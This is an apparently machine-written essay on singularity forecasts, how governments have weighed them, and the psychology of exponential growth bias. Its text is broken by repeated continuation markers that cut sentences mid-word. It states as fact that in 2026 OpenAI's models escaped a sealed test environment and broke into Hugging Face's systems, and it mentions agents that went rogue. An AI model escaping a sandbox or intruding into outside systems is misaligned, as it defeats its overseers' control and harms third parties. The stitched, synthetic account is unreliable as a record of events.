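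Sceptics have interests too. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, has dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". His company sells the chips that most AI developers depend on, so he might well prefer that governments didn't worry about runaway machines. The 2025 AAAI panel also wondered whether companies gain from the idea that their product will end humanity.

### The announcements of 2026

In 2026 several of the most powerful people in the industry began to say the singularity was already happening. Elon Musk said it had arrived, probably more than once, since Marcus dates the statement to January and The Week describes a post on X a few weeks before Altman's July interview. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". On 25 July Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He expected it to be "hugely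 positive", according to the University of Sydney (2026).

His announcement came at an awkward time, days after OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press quickly began to treat his announcement and the break-in as one story.

Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the term. Altman came closest in his 2025 essay, where he called the use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but acknowledged that this differed from a system rewriting its own code without human help. Reporters had to supply their own definition. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, defined the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself, with rapid progress that may be hard to control. The table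 compares that definition with three older ones.

| Definition | What it requires | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | Not met |
| Vinge, 1993 | Minds of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the world stop working | Not met, but his period runs until 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 and later | A merger of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s | Not met, and not due for about twenty years |
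| Zahn, 2026 | AI that can improve itself, with progress that may be hard to control | Partly met, since AI speeds up AI research but people still run it |

Good's definition is the easiest to check, because one clear failure is enough to show that a machine doesn't meet it. For a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, Marcus listed ten tasks that an AI as good as the best humans should manage. By his count, current systems can do no more than two. Marcus isn't a neutral judge of his own bet, but even a much more generous score would leave AI short of Good's definition.

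Bostrom, who takes superintelligence seriously, also sees a large gap. He told *Business Insider* that current AI resembles a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", because it doesn't keep learning from experience.

Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He points out that companies that boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly hiring again, and that the promised age of abundance hasn't arrived. Both points are fair replies to the industry's advertising, but none of the four definitions mentions jobs or abundance.

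Within a week, Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected Altman's claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. In the university's version of the article, dated 31 July, they stress that AI can't yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. This is true of an AI model in everyday use, which generally stays as its developers trained it. But Good's explosion needs only a machine that can design a better successor, even if it can't change itself, and AI systems already do part of that work. Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. Williams cites an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that AI itself probably caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models. On the press definition, then, Altman was exaggerating something real.

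They also disagreed with the press about the Hugging Face break-in. Riemer and Peter considered it a gross failure of security at OpenAI, and thought people mistook it for an awakening because they imagine a mind behind any machine that talks. Marcus added that a human had started the test, with the usual safeguards switched off. He is right that an accident in a test isn't technological growth beyond human control. He also says we could shut AI off if we wanted to, but that is less reassuring because he thinks greed stops us.

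Marcus thought Hassabis's "foothills" the safer description. It is, mainly because almost nothing that happens in the next few years could contradict it.

### Accepting the direction and rejecting the timetable

The trends behind the singularity can be measured even though the term is vague. Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, but they can measure how much coal Britain mined and how much cotton it spun. Likewise, the figures for computing power and for what AI systems can do don't depend on the word "singularity". The vagueness becomes a problem when a forecaster moves from those figures to the claim that human affairs will change beyond recognition. The sceptics' best point is that nobody has said how much computing power, or how capable a machine, such a change would take, and improving chips doesn't resolve this.

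Surveys don't settle much, because they record opinion. AI researchers' opinions are good evidence about the weaknesses of methods they use every day, but weaker evidence about what people will invent next. If a panel gives no reasons, others can't check its judgment. Singularity forecasters can also cite expert opinion. Williams notes that some pioneers of AI, and some people with impressive forecasting records, take imminent superintelligence seriously.

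Williams, writing on 22 November 2026, is what he calls a "responsible" sceptic. He says many people who work on AI and its safety expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years, become far more capable than the best humans soon afterwards, and then transform the world very quickly. He doubts all of this, partly because extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But he knows of no argument that he thinks refutes it, and he rejects the idea that human abilities depend on something mysterious that machines could never have. He thinks the sceptics' best arguments show at most that the forecasters are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

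Sceptics who accept the direction of change concede less than they seem to, because a singularity forecast is mainly a claim about speed. Someone who thinks machines will overtake people gradually over two centuries agrees with Kurzweil about the direction but rejects the singularity completely.

The definition of the singularity matters for how sceptics should describe their disagreement. Marcus accepts that superintelligence may come one day, though probably not this decade, and thinks it could escape our control unless work on AI safety improves a great deal. He expects the merger of minds and machines that Kurzweil hopes for to take many decades or even centuries. So he firmly rejects what Altman and Musk said in 2026, but his view is compatible with Kurzweil's date of 2045 if only machine intelligence is considered.

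## How governments have judged singularity claims

Governments have to plan for AI before scientists agree about its future, so officials collect expert opinion, summarize it in a sentence about dates, and base budgets and laws on that summary. The summary can easily leave out the range of the experts' estimates and the reasons behind them.

### The White House report of 2016

The clearest example is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the US National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The council produced it in President Obama's last year, after five public workshops and 161 written responses. The report endorsed what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI (its term for AGI) was "at least decades" away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent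 machines "should have little impact on current policy".

Another reason for the council's conclusion was that it thought the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. If so, the probability of superintelligence hardly matters yet, and officials should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and pay for research on later ones. This argument has some merit, because engineers who learn to make a self-driving car reliable also learn something about controlling more capable machines. But the argument holds only while general AI is far off. A government that expected it within five years might license the largest AI projects or negotiate limits with other countries, steps it would be unlikely to take just to stop a bank's software from discriminating.

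The evidence for the date was weaker than the word "consensus" suggests. In a footnote, the council said that expert estimates ranged from 2030, then only fourteen years off, to centuries away. It warned of a long history of excessive optimism about AI. In 1957, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. The council also noted that AI had improved faster than experts expected since about 2010. The best error rate on a well-known image-recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%.

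The council also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which the median answers were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Those answers are hard to reconcile with the covering letter, in which Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. A straight line between the two survey answers gives about a 40% chance by 2036, when those 20 years end. Some respondents had attended a conference on AGI and were probably more hopeful than most. But the same calculation for the survey's most-cited AI researchers, whose median date for a 50% chance was 2050, still gives more than a quarter.

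The council cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates, and a reason to be cautious about the council's own 20-year forecast, which runs until 2036.

The written responses help explain where the consensus came from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very capable AI, reprints extracts from them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, told officials that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, said that a singularity was decades away and might never happen. AAAI's own panel had reached much the same opinion in 2009.

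Ed Felten, the Princeton computer scientist who co-chaired the subcommittee responsible for the report, gave his own reasons for doubt in blog posts in early 2018, after he had left government. He argued that an exponential curve has no special point at which everything changes, and that machines able to improve themselves need not improve explosively. Other people can check these arguments, which makes them better reasons for doubt than a consensus.

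The sharpest criticism from the other side came from Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002. The council had written that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) compared it instead to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's impact and did so to avoid alarming the public.

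Hibbard cites evidence that the mind has a physical basis and concludes that technology will eventually produce brains better than ours. Artificial brains could vary in intelligence as much as ships vary in size. Rich people could buy bigger ones and use them to get richer, until ordinary humans could no longer follow the most important policy debates. Hibbard therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, whereas the council had recommended openness mainly for systems that state and local governments run with federal money.

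Hibbard gives no evidence about the officials' motives. He also gives no date, so his argument doesn't contradict "at least decades", but it challenges the claim that the right policies are the same either way. If he is right about where AI is heading, a government has reason to set strong rules on openness early, while the public still has the power to insist on them.

The council planned to watch for warning signs. Researchers had suggested some, including a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person, and a program that could use what it learned from translating English into Spanish to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. By 2026 a single language model could translate between these languages and write the poetry, but no robot could do all the housework. Obama was relaxed about the timing, telling *Wired* that if signs of general intelligence appeared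 over three or five decades, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out".

This only works if governments can see what the laboratories are doing, and the National Science and Technology Council reasonably acknowledged that competition might make companies more secretive. In June 2026 more than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, which called for more control over AI in their field. The press coverage listed by Universiteit Leiden (2026) includes a headline in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* quoting a complaint that OpenAI was not at all open about exactly what it had done.

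### Advice to the Pentagon, Parliament and Congress

In January 2017 the US Defense Department received *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) from JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, often in secret. JASON acknowledged that neural networks had "jolted" the field since 2010 with "broad and unforeseen successes" (Federation of American Scientists, 2017), but it saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI" (quoted in IT Pro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*). According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON thought claims that AI threatened human existence were "uninformed" at best, and considered human-like AI at most a small part of what mattered to the department.

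Both headlines overstate what JASON said. A lack of signs in 2017 is good evidence about the next few years only if signs appear well in advance, and JASON had just described a series of successes that nobody foresaw. Five months later, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. JASON also pointed out that engineers had no established way to verify that a neural network would behave as intended. That warning has held up better, and it matters for weapons whether or not AGI ever arrives.

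Britain's House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which reported in April 2018, mostly left superintelligence aside. It wrote about existing kinds of AI, asking who controls the data, what would happen to jobs and whether people could get an explanation of software's decisions. Even without a forecast of a singularity, it proposed as one of five principles for a national code that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

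Another Lords committee did make a forecast six years later. By then the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged it almost certain that no existential risk would materialise within three years and highly likely that none would within ten. Readers can eventually check this forecast because it gives a probability and a deadline, unlike "at least decades". According to SCL, a British society for technology law, the committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to economic opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that a few large companies might capture the regulators.

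Politicians haven't always dismissed singularity claims. In March 2007 the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee published *Nanotechnology: The Future Is Coming Sooner Than You Think* under the name of its senior Republican, Jim Saxton. Its section on the singularity described a time after 2020 when scientific advances might gather their own momentum and make society incomparably different. It listed the assumptions behind the forecast, including that intelligent machines would begin to make discoveries too complex for people. The study didn't endorse the forecast, but it treated it as a serious possibility when most AI researchers did not.

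The study also wrongly claimed that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where its growth rate becomes almost infinite, and called that point the singularity. Only hyperbolic growth has such a point. A sympathetic official account could therefore be as careless as a hostile one. The study carried little authority as policy, because it came from one congressional office and was not binding.

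### Von der Leyen and the scientists

The most public dispute of this kind began on 20 May 2025, when the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2025), asked for a more flexible EU budget in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*. According to the text republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the EU had designed its current budget in 2019 and 2020 and had allocated 90% of it in advance. As an example of how quickly things change, she said that during the last budget negotiations "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but now "we expect this to happen already next year".

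The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Commission for the evidence. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually produced statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen on 10 November from 73 scientists in Europe, Britain and North America.

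The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) quotes at length from the scientists' letter to the EU Commission President. The signatories call her claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and describe the executives' statements as marketing, driven by profit and ideology. They say that by repeating the claim she damaged Europe's reputation as a reliable source of scientific knowledge and fed a speculative bubble. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, they asked her to retract her statement, check companies' claims carefully and seek impartial evidence.

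A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested and that planning should allow for different scenarios. That position was sensible but misdescribed the speech, since "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction. The spokesperson was right that approaching human reasoning is different from matching it, a distinction missing from MLex's summary. But "approach" is so vague that the original claim was hard to test. By the end of 2026, AI systems were finding new mathematical proofs but still couldn't learn a job from experience as a new employee does, so both sides can claim they were right.

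The scientists were right about the sources. Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, but that it might take much longer. If officials relied on that essay, they repeated the date without his caveat. The older date of 2050 was no more widely agreed than the new one, since the survey that US officials cited in 2016 had a median of 2040. The Commission has its own scientific advisers, and could have given a range and explained where it came from.

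Other parts of the letter are weaker. The signatories contrasted the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but nobody can formally prove a forecast about technology, including a sceptical one. Von der Leyen's budget argument also does not depend on the forecast. If nobody knows whether AI will approach human reasoning in one year or in twenty-five, there is even more reason to keep some money unallocated.

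A week after the letter appeared, when more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed it, two of its supporters made a stronger case by looking at spending. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) point out that the Commission, in its plan for AI, expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and 48% of the electricity in the area around Dublin in 2023. Electricity grids and data centres are expensive, and governments can't easily use them for something else if the forecast is wrong.

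Von der Leyen cited the industry's leaders again in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026, this time in favour of restraint. She supported calls from the heads of the leading American laboratories to slow the development of self-improving models. According to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026), a Reuters report, she told members that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too". She promised to invite the laboratories to talks and to work with Canada, Britain and other countries on testing models.

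Anyone who rejected her sources in 2025 should apply the same standard to them in 2026. A company's call to slow down is somewhat more believable than a boast, because a company that slows down gives up sales. But a slowdown can also suit companies that are already ahead, and calling for one advertises the power of their products. The recent incidents she also cited, in which AI agents had gone rogue, are better evidence because outsiders can investigate them. The next day, Euronews asked in *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) whether the EU could deliver on her pledge. Europe can regulate what companies sell there, but most of the development she wanted to slow takes place in the United States.

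### Washington and Westminster in 2025 and 2026

American officials rejected the forecasts. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. In those narratives, the leading model would improve itself in a rapid takeoff and leave all the others behind. Sacks argued that the best models were instead clustering at similar levels of performance. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said that events had effectively proved it wrong.

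Sacks at least offered evidence. If one laboratory had already entered runaway self-improvement, the most obvious sign would be a widening gap between it and its rivals. But several laboratories could speed up together, especially if they hire each other's staff and use similar methods and chips. Clustering among laboratories therefore counts against a takeoff with a single winner, but it is little guide to how fast the whole field will move. A few months' results also could not settle a forecast about the following years.

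Sacks and Krishnan didn't speak for everyone in the administration. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within three years. It plainly worried him. When asked about a pause, he said that China might not pause too, and that Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

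Vance's answer shows that an official's opinion of regulation is a poor guide to his opinion of the forecast. He took rapid progress seriously, and so doubted that his country could risk stopping. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, doubted the forecast and opposed acting on it. In 2016 it told the White House that a runaway AI was speculative and that officials shouldn't discuss AI in alarming terms. Shrishak and Birhane also doubt the forecast, but they want governments to be stricter with AI companies. In the responses that MIRI reprinted, Stephen Smith was also sceptical about superintelligence, but he asked the government to consider limits on how fast and how widely machines make decisions.

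British peers have disagreed just as clearly. In a debate he secured on superintelligence, Lord Fairfax urged the government to protect humanity from risks including extinction, and feared it had perhaps five years to do so (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). That month another member asked what had happened to the government's promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). In February, Lord Ranger told the House that most experts expected AGI, which he equated with the singularity, between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". He then turned to what ministers were doing for small AI businesses (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026).

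Kurzweil uses his dates to argue that the greatest change in history is close, but Ranger used almost the same dates to argue that it could wait. Fourteen years is a long time for a government that must face an election within five, but not in the working life of a power station or the education of a child starting school.

In February 2026 the second *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave governments a range of scenarios instead of a date. The experts thought that between then and 2030 progress might slow or level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Officials can't plan for all these futures in the same way, so the range is less convenient for them than the White House's "at least decades" of ten years earlier.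 But it preserves the disagreement that the White House had reduced to a consensus, and it gives officials specific developments to monitor.

The United States government began using the term "superintelligence" officially that autumn, but did not adopt binding rules. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing. At about the same time, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

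Signing the accord doesn't commit anyone to a forecast, despite the "Super Intelligence" in its title. It gives no date for superintelligence and doesn't depend on one, since an outside auditor is useful for the models companies already have. Governments also appear able to cooperate on AI risks without agreeing on terminology. Four days before the accord, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks that Washington called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

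### Caution and preparation

The best argument for official caution is that governments spend other people's money and restrict other people's freedom, so they should be able to show voters, auditors and courts why. A survey of opinion or an executive's prediction is poor support for a law, especially when the executive's company stands to gain. Existing harms are much easier to document. If a public agency's software wrongly refuses people benefits, investigators can count the victims and check whether a new rule helps. Work on superintelligence leaves officials less time to help those people.

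False alarms also do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to several hundred cases of a paralysing illness. A false alarm about AI could delay useful medical software, or leave the market to a few companies large enough to afford the paperwork. The council's 2016 report quotes Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, whose main worry was that there was too little AI to raise productivity. Governments that act on a dramatic forecast that proves wrong will also find it harder to persuade people the next time.

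The reply is that governments prepare for unlikely events all the time. The Dutch built the sea defences along their most populated coast to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years, and nobody accuses them of predicting one. What matters is whether preparation is worth its price, which it is when

p × s × L > C

Here p is the probability of the event, L is the loss it would cause, s is the share of that loss that preparation would prevent, and C is the cost of preparing. Suppose the loss would be $10 trillion and preparation would prevent 1% of it, or $100 billion. A $1 billion programme of testing and research is then worthwhile if the probability is above 1%, while a $20 billion restriction is worthwhile if it is above 20%. Someone who thinks a singularity quite unlikely can therefore support the programme and oppose the restriction.

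The comparison with floods is imperfect, because engineers estimate the chance of a storm from long records of tides, and no such record exists for singularities. The formula also stops being useful if the loss is human extinction and someone values that as practically infinite, since even a one-in-a-billion chance would then justify any expense. Officials need some reason to think a danger is more than a bare possibility, and the wide disagreement among the experts in Bengio's group gives them one. p doesn't need to be precise when preparation is cheap.

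Bengio's group calls the timing problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that prove useless if they act early, or be unprepared if they wait. The danger of waiting depends on how much warning they get. Suppose a country needs five years to pass laws, train inspectors and agree on terms with its neighbours. If warning signs appear ten years ahead, it can wait for them, as Obama expected later generations to do. If AI research begins to speed itself up and the signs appear only one year ahead, the country will be four years late. A government that waits for clear signs is therefore relying on progress being gradual, which the forecasters dispute.

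## Whether expert scepticism comes from linear intuition

Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on the error Kurzweil describes, which they call exponential growth bias. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of the research, repeats their definition.

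### What people get wrong

In the classic experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave participants an index of air pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to predict intuitively the level five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the same growth would bring the index to about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, report that 90% of the participants predicted less than half the correct value, and two-thirds predicted less than a tenth of it. Participants who saw a graph instead of numbers underestimated the growth even more.

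Wagenaar and Sagaria also explained exponential growth to participants beforehand, and tested members of a conservation committee of the Pennsylvania legislature, who dealt with growth in their work. Neither the explanation nor the experience helped much. In 1979 Wagenaar and Han Timmers showed people duckweed spreading over a pond instead of numbers, and people still underestimated the growth.

According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978), people correctly multiply by a constant factor rather than adding a constant amount, but the factor they use is much too small. The pollution index grew by 172% a year, while typical answers fit growth of about 22% a year or a little more. Starting from 148, five years of 22% growth gives about 400, and adding the latest yearly increase five times gives 613. Both are so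 far below the correct figure of about 22,000 that it is hard to tell from a rising series which method people use.

A falling series can show whether people extend a straight line, because such a line reaches zero too soon. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, gave falling series to 35 students in Utrecht in 1977. The students expected too slow a decline, so they can't have been extending a straight line. They were also far more accurate than people given growing series. When a quantity fell by 59% a year, the median student answered as if it fell by about 49%, and the best quarter of the students were roughly right.

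Engineers often follow technology through falling prices, such as the cost of a calculation or of a letter of DNA, and people judge this kind of series fairly well. That matters for Kurzweil's charge that expert scepticism comes from linear intuition.

The scale of a graph also affects how well people extend exponential trends. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. Mathematical knowledge and a logarithmic scale both reduced the error. Each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so an exponential curve looks straight and people can extend it by eye, as Hutzler and colleagues (2021) expected in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. Chip engineers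 usually plot Moore's law this way, so if they habitually extended straight lines, they would arrive at Kurzweil's forecast.

### Money and the coronavirus

In 2009, Stango and Zinman looked for the bias in household finance, using national surveys of American families. The surveys asked people how much they would expect to repay in total if they bought $1,000 of furniture in twelve monthly instalments, and then what interest rate that implied. A total of $1,200 implies a rate of about 35%, not the 20% suggested by dividing $200 of interest by $1,000, because the buyer owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Almost everyone underestimated the rate, and the households with the largest errors borrowed more and saved less.

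The mistake may well cost people money, but it has more to do with shrinking debt than with growing technology. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) comes closer to Kurzweil's claim. In one of its experiments, most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line for 40 years. At 7% interest, straight-line growth would turn $1,000 into $3,800, while compounding turns it into about $15,000.

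*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020) is the most useful study for judging the charge because it also tested remedies. Lammers, Crusius and Gast recruited Americans online in the second half of March 2020, when cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. In the first of three studies, participants guessed the total cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed an almost straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

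In the second study, some participants first read three sentences telling them that cases double every three days and that many people wrongly imagine steady growth. The warning reduced the error but did not remove it. In the third study, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. Those who first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number.

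So the bias is real, and a little help can reduce it. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* also reports some success with short lessons in Germany. Earlier attempts at instruction had failed, and Lammers and colleagues suggest that it worked in 2020 because the threat was personal and constantly in the news.

### What the experiments say about experts

None of these experiments asked scientists or professional forecasters to predict the technology they work on. The closest is a 2009 study by Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer on how laypeople and experts judge the effects of economic growth. Lammers and colleagues cite it among the evidence that the bias persists despite mathematical training and relevant experience. In *Responding Linearly in Nonlinear Problems*, Dutt and Gonzalez included people from policy backgrounds, but asked them how removing carbon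 dioxide affects the time it stays in the atmosphere, which isn't a growth forecast.

Teichman and Zamir extend the diagnosis to governments, using the bias to explain slow responses to Covid-19, and *Is my visualization better than yours?* says that officials misperceived the epidemic's growth as the public did. This may be right, but some officials could have understood the growth and delayed because lockdowns were expensive and unpopular. Inferring the bias from a slow response has the same weakness as inferring it from a low forecast, because either can have other causes.

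Timmers and Wagenaar also gave their students 30 seconds for each problem and told them not to use formal mathematics, whereas an economist writing a forecast can spend months on it and use a spreadsheet. Intuition can still bias the forecast by influencing which assumptions look reasonable. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, studied how poorly people recognise their own errors in such tasks. An expert's claim to have allowed for exponential growth is therefore weak evidence unless the calculation is shown.

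A more serious difference is that the students had to assume nothing would stop the trend, which gave each problem a correct answer. Sceptics of the singularity mostly dispute that assumption, and someone can dispute it even if they calculate exponential growth correctly.

### The solar projections

Energy forecasts offer a test outside the laboratory. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. Its projections for solar panels became notorious for being too low. The table gives rounded figures, in gigawatts (GW) of capacity, from the main scenario in four editions.

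| Edition | Projected total | Average yearly addition implied | Added in the year before the edition | When the world reached the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 244 GW by 2030 | 10 GW | 7 GW | 2016 |
| 2010 | 180 GW by 2024 | 10 GW | 7 GW | Early 2015 |
| 2015 | 1,070 GW by 2040 | 34 GW | 40 GW | 2022 |
| 2017 | 2,070 GW by 2040 | 74 GW | 75 GW | 2024 or 2025, depending on the count |

Between 2009 and 2024, solar capacity grew from about 23 GW to about 2,200 GW, doubling roughly every two years and three months. The 2017 edition forecast that companies would keep installing panels at almost exactly the previous year's rate for more than two decades. This forecast matches the intuitive linear view very closely.

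The other editions match it less well. The 2009 and 2010 editions projected that installation would speed up somewhat, and the 2015 edition projected that it would slow down. Someone who extended the current rate without noticing would have no reason to expect a slowdown. The agency's figures also come from a large computer model of energy supply and demand, not from a line drawn by eye.

The IEA's explanation is that these were scenarios, not forecasts. The main scenario shows what would follow from policies that governments have adopted or announced. Early solar power depended heavily on subsidies. Germany, for example, guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for twenty years. If such schemes expire in a model and no new ones replace them, the model will show installation levelling off.

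This explains part of the error, but the agency also published a scenario in which governments adopted much stronger climate policies, and that fell well short too. If policy had been the whole problem, that scenario should have been about right, or too high, since governments did less than it assumed. The agency had also underestimated how far prices would fall. Panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, as more sales led to more and better factories, so solar power spread to countries that had never subsidised it generously.

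Caution may have contributed too. A government that counts on power stations nobody builds may face blackouts, while one that ends up with too much electricity has only wasted money. That could justify one low projection, but it hardly justifies repeating an error in the same direction for most of a decade, with new results coming in every year. Greenpeace also guessed too low, though it had good reason to be hopeful about solar power. In 2009 it expected 921 GW by 2030, and the world passed that by 2022.

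Policy and cost assumptions are therefore the best-supported explanation. Linear intuition could still have played a part if analysts found a flat line of yearly installations reasonable and didn't question the assumptions behind it. The published totals can't show whether this happened.

### Three ways to reach a low forecast

Kurzweil's charge of linear thinking fits experts who assume, without noticing, that progress will continue at today's rate. Other experts consider exponential growth and reject it because they have a model in which growth slows. Modis uses S-curves, and Bloom and his colleagues argue that research productivity is falling. Still others, like Boden, refuse to extrapolate so far ahead.

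Forecasters often treat all of these people as having made the same mistake. The essay *empiricists vs extrapolators*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes the repeated underestimation of AI as "exponential blindness". Its example is a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers doubted METR's extrapolation of the length of task that AI systems can complete. They fitted an S-curve to METR's figures and argued that the fastest growth was already over. They could be badly wrong, but they had clearly noticed the exponential trend, since they proposed a different curve to replace it.

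A questioner could usually find out how an expert arrived at a low forecast, for example by asking for estimates at several dates. Suppose computing power doubles every two years, growing about 41% in the first year. Someone who adds that first year's increase every year will expect about 5 times today's level after ten years and 9 times after twenty. Someone who expects an S-curve with a ceiling at 100 times today's level will expect about 24 times and 91 times. Steady doubling gives 32 times and 1,024 times. After ten years, the straight-line forecast is already far below steady doubling, while the S-curve is still fairly close to it.

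Another way is to use the method from the third coronavirus study and ask for the ten-year estimate again in two-year steps. An expert whose answer jumps from 5 to 30 was probably relying on linear intuition the first time. If the answer stays the same, the expert should be able to explain why and name a measurement that would change it. Bloom, for instance, would have to reconsider if the same number of researchers began to produce steady exponential growth across the whole economy.

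An expert who refuses to extrapolate will give no figure, or an extremely wide range. Asking about low forecasts tests this position, because an expert who thinks the technology of 2050 is unknowable should doubt a confident prediction of little change just as much as one of rapid change. If the expert instead plans as if the future will resemble the present, they are extending today's rate of change.

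Kurzweil doesn't report asking the Nobel laureate or the speakers at the 2003 conference any questions of this kind, so he can't show which of them were relying on linear intuition.

### A biased belief can still be true

Even if Kurzweil were right about how the sceptics reason, their conclusion could still be correct. For example, world population in 1975 was about 4.07 billion and growing by 1.85%, or 75 million people, a year. A demographer who carelessly kept adding 75 million a year would have predicted about 7.4 billion people for 2020, while carefully compounding the growth rate would have given about 9.3 billion. The actual figure was about 7.8 billion, which is closer to the careless forecast.

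Finding a bias does affect how much weight an opinion deserves. Suppose somebody showed that all the members of AAAI's 2009 panel had simply assumed progress would continue at the previous decade's pace. Their agreement would no longer be evidence against an intelligence explosion, because they would have said the same thing whether or not one was coming. The probability of an explosion would then rise only to what the other evidence supported. Arguments that don't rely on the panel's judgement, such as the one from falling research productivity, would be as good as before.

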